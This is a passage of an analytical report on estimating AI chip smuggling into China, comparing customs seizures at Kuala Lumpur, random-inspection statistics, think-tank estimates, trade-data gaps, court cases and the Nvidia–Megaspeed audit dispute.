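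The strength of an unsuccessful search as evidence against diversion depends on how likely it was to detect diversion if it was happening. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that diverters are using Malaysia. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting them finds nothing, that probability should fall to about 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting them, the probability should fall only to about 47%. The 2025 inquiry was probably closer to the second case for goods in transit, though it may have been more informative about data centres.

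The 2026 seizures do not prove that the minister was wrong in 2025. The network may have started using the airport later, perhaps because another route closed.

### What a seizure does establish

Even a single seizure is good evidence that diversion occurs. If the Malaysian account is correct, somebody obtained 72 AI servers and flew them as far as the free zone in Kuala Lumpur with a false description in the papers, and earlier checks by sellers, forwarders and officials in the country of departure did not stop them. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the June seizure, a Malaysian company had facilitated the shipment, knowingly or not.

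The October find suggests that the route was still usable after the June seizure, or at least that someone believed it was. Together, the two finds show that at least 102 servers were sent along the route, regardless of the interception rate. None of this depends on China being the destination, which customs has not confirmed.

These facts may be more useful to officers and investigators than an estimate of N. An officer can look for the same description, and an investigator can ask who else the local firm has worked for. But the facts do not show whether Kuala Lumpur is the main route for diverted servers or a minor one where officers happened to look.

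Comparing seizures with a very large prosecution does not help much in estimating the scale of diversion either. Bloomberg reported that US prosecutors had charged Supermicro's co-founder with diverting servers. Their alleged total value of $2.5 billion is about 100 times that of the two Kuala Lumpur consignments. This ratio does not imply an interception rate of 1%, because the two figures cover different periods and routes, and the US figure is an allegation about a whole scheme, not a measurement of the trade.

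### How random inspections could measure the rate

Customs officers normally inspect the most suspicious shipments, so their results are a poor guide to the rest. If they opened crates from a random sample of all shipments, they could estimate the number of illicit ones without guessing the interception rate.

Suppose officers open 300 randomly chosen shipments and find no diverted AI servers. If a share p of all shipments contained diverted servers, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. Customs could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of shipments contained them. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n inspections with no finds.

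An upper limit of 1% on the share of shipments containing diverted servers would be too high to be useful for all of an airport's cargo, since it would allow up to 10,000 such shipments in every million. If only one shipment in 10,000 contained diverted servers, officers would need to open about 30,000 shipments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Customs agencies could estimate the scale of diversion much better by sampling from a narrower group, such as transit shipments declared as computer or electronic parts with boxes over 100 kilograms. If an airport handled 2,000 of these a year and inspectors found no diverted servers in a random sample of 300, then probably fewer than 20 of the 2,000 contained them. Three hundred inspections a year is a little more than one per working day.

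If inspectors found two illicit shipments among the 300, this would suggest 0.7% of the group was illicit, with a 95% range of about 0.1% to 2.4%. For a group of 2,000, that is about 13 illicit shipments, with a range of 2 to 48. The range is still wide, but it is based on a measurement. An estimate from two ordinary seizures could be anywhere from 2 shipments to over 700, depending on the assumed interception rate.

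The method works only if officers can recognise AI servers. If they miss half of the ones they see, the upper limit after 300 clean inspections doubles to about 2%. The sample must also be random. An officer who skips crates with a tight connection, or a forwarder who hears about the list in advance, could bias it. Smugglers could also declare smaller boxes to stay out of the sampled group, so customs would need to take a few samples from other cargo.

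Customs services already use random searches to estimate how many violations they miss. In COMPEX, a long-running United States programme, officers search randomly chosen travellers and vehicles that they would otherwise have let through, and the agency compares the results with those of ordinary searches. The same comparison for AI servers would let Malaysia estimate its own interception rate. Dividing the number of seizures by that rate would then give an estimate of total diversion.

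## Other ways of estimating how many chips are diverted

Researchers can estimate diversion without guessing an interception rate by using sources such as court cases, interviews with resellers in China, trade statistics and manufacturers' sales lists. The best-known estimates are that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and about 280,000 in 2025. Either number could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

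### Estimates built from known cases

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. According to the report, existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on smuggling, so CNAS used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 6% of China's computing capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them.

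In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives a newer estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5. Epoch AI's total is about 466,000 physical chips.

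Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. One starts outside China, with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then divided it by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have discovered. It assumed a median rate of 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%).

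The estimate depends heavily on that rate. In a simplified version, if chips on the list equivalent to 150,000 H100s actually reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The 25% detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It should be higher than the share of chips that customs intercepts, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find earlier shipments in the offender's records, long after the servers have gone.

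Epoch AI's other calculation draws on journalists' interviews with people who sell smuggled chips in China. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors and, following CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. The full simulation, covering both years, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sales per vendor is the weakest input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom.

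| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors. Epoch AI's two calculations also overlap, because five of the alleged cases appear in both. When Epoch AI averaged the two, the combined range started at 290,000, higher than the low end of either calculation. That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two calculations are unrelated.

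ChinaTalk has also compared supply with demand. One of its analysts put China's total AI computing power, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services, at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk then estimated that China's AI workloads need 2.8 million. The match is weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled. Without the 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, supply would fall to about 2.25 million, and the demand estimate involves too much guesswork, as its author admits, to distinguish that from 2.7 million.

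### Trade statistics

A server sold across a border should appear twice in official statistics, once as an export and once as an import. If the importing country records many more servers than the exporting country, someone may have hidden some of the exports.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be 8,000 to 18,000 servers at the price of $180,000 to $400,000 each that Malaysian customs reported at Kuala Lumpur. At eight chips per server, that would be 64,000 to 142,000 chips.

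Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese import figures because selling them is not illegal in China, so a shipper who had a strong reason to lie about a server leaving Malaysia has much less reason to lie when it reaches Shenzhen. That may have changed in late 2025, when Chinese customs began strict checks on Nvidia chips.

Honest trade can produce the same kind of gap. Countries normally record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination known to the exporter. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Supermicro's new capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. If a distributor in Singapore buys a Malaysian server and resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.

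In this invented example, every server is worth $300,000.

| What happened in one year | Malaysia's recorded exports to China | China's recorded imports from Malaysia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 servers sold directly and declared correctly | $30 million | $30 million | 0 |
| 40 Malaysian-made servers resold by a Singapore distributor | 0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 20 incomplete servers, declared as parts on departure and as computers on arrival | 0 | $6 million | $6 million |
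| 10 servers that left in late December and arrived in January | 0, because Malaysia counted them the year before | $3 million | $3 million |
| 30 smuggled servers, declared as components on departure and as Malaysian servers on arrival | 0 | $9 million | $9 million |
| 50 Taiwanese servers smuggled through a Malaysian free zone | 0 | 0, because China counts them as Taiwanese | 0 |
| Total | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |

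Smuggling accounts for $9 million of the $30 million gap. But the smugglers moved 80 servers worth $24 million, and most of those servers are not reflected in the gap.

An analyst could remove the tariff error by adding parts to complete computers on both sides, but that would also hide the 30 smuggled servers, because Malaysia would have counted them as parts. Timing is a smaller problem. Air cargo takes days, so few servers leave in one year and arrive in the next, and the effect over two years should be minor.

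The Kuala Lumpur servers came from another Asian country. If they were bound for China and the importer had declared their true origin, they would have belonged in the last row. Epoch AI's $3.2 billion figure and the airport seizures may therefore involve mostly different goods. The gap justifies investigation, but Malaysia's own server industry could explain much of it.

Looking at individual shipments avoids some of these errors. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, only slightly more than one of the Kuala Lumpur consignments. C4ADS also found, in Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026, that universities and research institutes bought at least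 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, so it would have missed a server declared as "computer components". C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Figures for goods entering a hub are even harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. But Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and buyers were hurrying to buy before the Biden administration's planned licensing system took effect. Fortune (2025) reported that buyers in Singapore accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's billing, while chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 1% of its revenue. That difference doesn't measure diversion, because a multinational company can pay from its Singapore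 office for servers that go straight to another country.

### Court records

Court cases give specific quantities that are easy to add up. The chip counts in this table come from Epoch AI, except those for Operation Gatekeeper's orders and for Taiwan.

| Case | Alleged value | Chips involved | Alleged to have reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's co-founder, United States | $2.5 billion | about 80,000 | At least $510 million worth |
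| Singapore | $390 million | about 15,600 | Unclear |
| Operation Gatekeeper, United States | $160 million | over 7,000 ordered | about 1,800 chips |
| Taiwan | about $41 million | 1,040 | 592 chips |
| ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, United States | Not included | about 2,000 | Unclear |
| Total | about $3.1 billion | about 106,000 | |

The total is too high as a count of proven smuggling. Most of the allegations have not been tried in court, and some chips either never left or went somewhere other than China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth went there. Epoch AI also had to guess the mix of chip models to convert the dollar figure into 80,000 chips.

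A total based on court cases undercounts smuggling because prosecutors can charge only schemes they have discovered, and they often do so long afterwards. The Supermicro charges became public in March 2026, almost a year after the April and May 2025 shipments that make up the $510 million. The total is therefore of very little use for estimating smuggling in 2026.

Investigators may also drop cases for reasons unrelated to the evidence. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source as saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and reports that Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI. If the insiders are right, the number of US prosecutions depends partly on decisions by senior officials.

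### Company records and audits

A manufacturer could visit its customers and check the serial numbers of their chips against its sales records, which would give a direct count of the chips missing from those customers. This would require a complete list of the serial numbers sold, access to every server, and an honest inspector.

The largest test of this method so far involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though they did not necessarily go to China.

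In October 2026, Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, wrote that US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Bloomberg published details of Nvidia's Megaspeed checks the following month, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises:

- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and it was 50,000 too low.
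- Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company.

The number 50,000 appears in both the site count and the sales count. If these are the same chips, Nvidia may have compared its site visits with a sales list that left them out, and nothing would then have seemed missing. That would fit its mid-November 2025 statement that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but didn't say how many chips it found there.

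Some of the chips may have been in storage. Huang told senators that customers often keep computers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that its general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. A letter from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in boxes. Boxed chips are legal and common, but they are much easier to move than installed ones.

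Another method is to compare a company's chip imports with its data centres' power capacity and electricity use. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centre capacity seemed to justify. At 1.25 to 1.75 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 working chips would draw roughly 60 to 90 megawatts before cooling, enough to be obvious on a data centre's electricity bill. If no such load can be found, the chips are either switched off or somewhere else.

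Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November that the US had confirmed a criminal investigation into the company, led by the Justice Department. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so a census that found every chip would cut the list by 39%. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

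### Resale prices

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers resell in China for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A premium that large shows that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but not how many smuggled chips they are getting. The premium could shrink because smugglers brought in more chips or because the United States licensed more sales.

Like the profits alleged in the Taiwan case, these prices imply an upper limit on the interception rate. A smuggler who sells at 1.5 times the purchase price breaks even after losing a third of the goods. If that premium is typical, the authorities can hardly be stopping more than a third of shipments year after year.

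Estimating a chip count from the value of smuggled sales requires the price smugglers charge, not the manufacturer's price. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each. Its figures for the Supermicro case imply $31,000 per chip, but that is a manufacturer's price. Dividing $1 billion by it would give about 32,000 chips, a third too many.

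### Chips that report their own location

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message from a server at a known place. The time it takes to reply sets a limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip was diverted, since the network may be congested. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise a smuggler could have another computer in Kuala Lumpur answer for it.

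If most chips used location verification, Nvidia or a regulator could subtract the number confirmed to be in permitted places from the number sold. The remainder would be an upper limit on diversion. It would probably be far too high at first, because it would include chips in boxes, broken chips and chips on networks with no outside connection. The method also couldn't find a crate of servers in a free zone, because the servers would be switched off.

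US law did not require such reports when Huang testified in December 2026. Kozlowskyj (2026) writes in *AI Chip Smuggling* that on 26 March Congress approved the Chip Security Act, which would put tracking technology into chips. But The Korea Times' story on the hearing describes it as a bill still under consideration, so the March vote was probably an earlier stage. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. It is unclear how many customers have installed it, and smugglers would have a strong reason not to install it.

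### The Malaysian seizures against the estimates

Epoch AI's range for 2025 is the closest comparison for the two Kuala Lumpur seizures, since there is no such estimate for 2026. For the smuggled total, the table assumes a price of $31,000 per chip, which is implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. For the seized servers, it uses the customs valuation of about $25 million.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
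|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China in 2025 | 110,000 | 280,000 | 751,000 |
| Approximate value | $3.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $23 billion |
| Seized chips as a share, at eight per server (816) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Seized chips as a share, at four per server (408) | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Seized value as a share | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The seized chips amount to less than 1% of even the low estimate. Reaching the central estimate would take about 690 consignments a year, or almost two a day, of the average size found at Kuala Lumpur (51 servers with eight chips each). That rate is not implausible for traffic spread over several countries, with some chips travelling in larger lots and some in suitcases.

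These percentages are not Malaysia's interception rate, because the estimates cover every route into China and customs has not confirmed that the seized servers were going there. If only a tenth of the chips in the central estimate passed through Malaysia, the seized share would be about 3%.

### The dispute over scale

Nvidia long maintained that there was no diversion to estimate. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee quotes Huang as saying "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". One argument Nvidia made was that its largest systems weigh almost two tonnes and are difficult to hide. This is reasonable for complete racks, but smugglers can send eight-chip servers as ordinary air cargo.

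The same letter cites a much larger figure from Culper Research, a short-seller, which claims that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Nvidia's computing revenue was roughly $160 billion that year, so China's share would be more than $30 billion, well above the $23 billion at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025. Short-sellers profit when a company's shares fall, which gives Culper a reason to choose a high number. Its figure also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those sales may be lawful.

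Some other large figures in the debate do not measure smuggling. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). That is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, but the Commerce Department had approved those sales. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that the server maker Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia for the eventual benefit of Chinese customers such as ByteDance. Those customers may have rented the servers remotely, which US rules generally allowed before November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate excludes such rentals.

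Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position at the Senate hearing on 3 December, when he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any chips.

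Senators asked how much Nvidia had known. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. His admission is consistent with both ends of Epoch AI's range, and the missing Megaspeed chips alone could change the total by tens of thousands.
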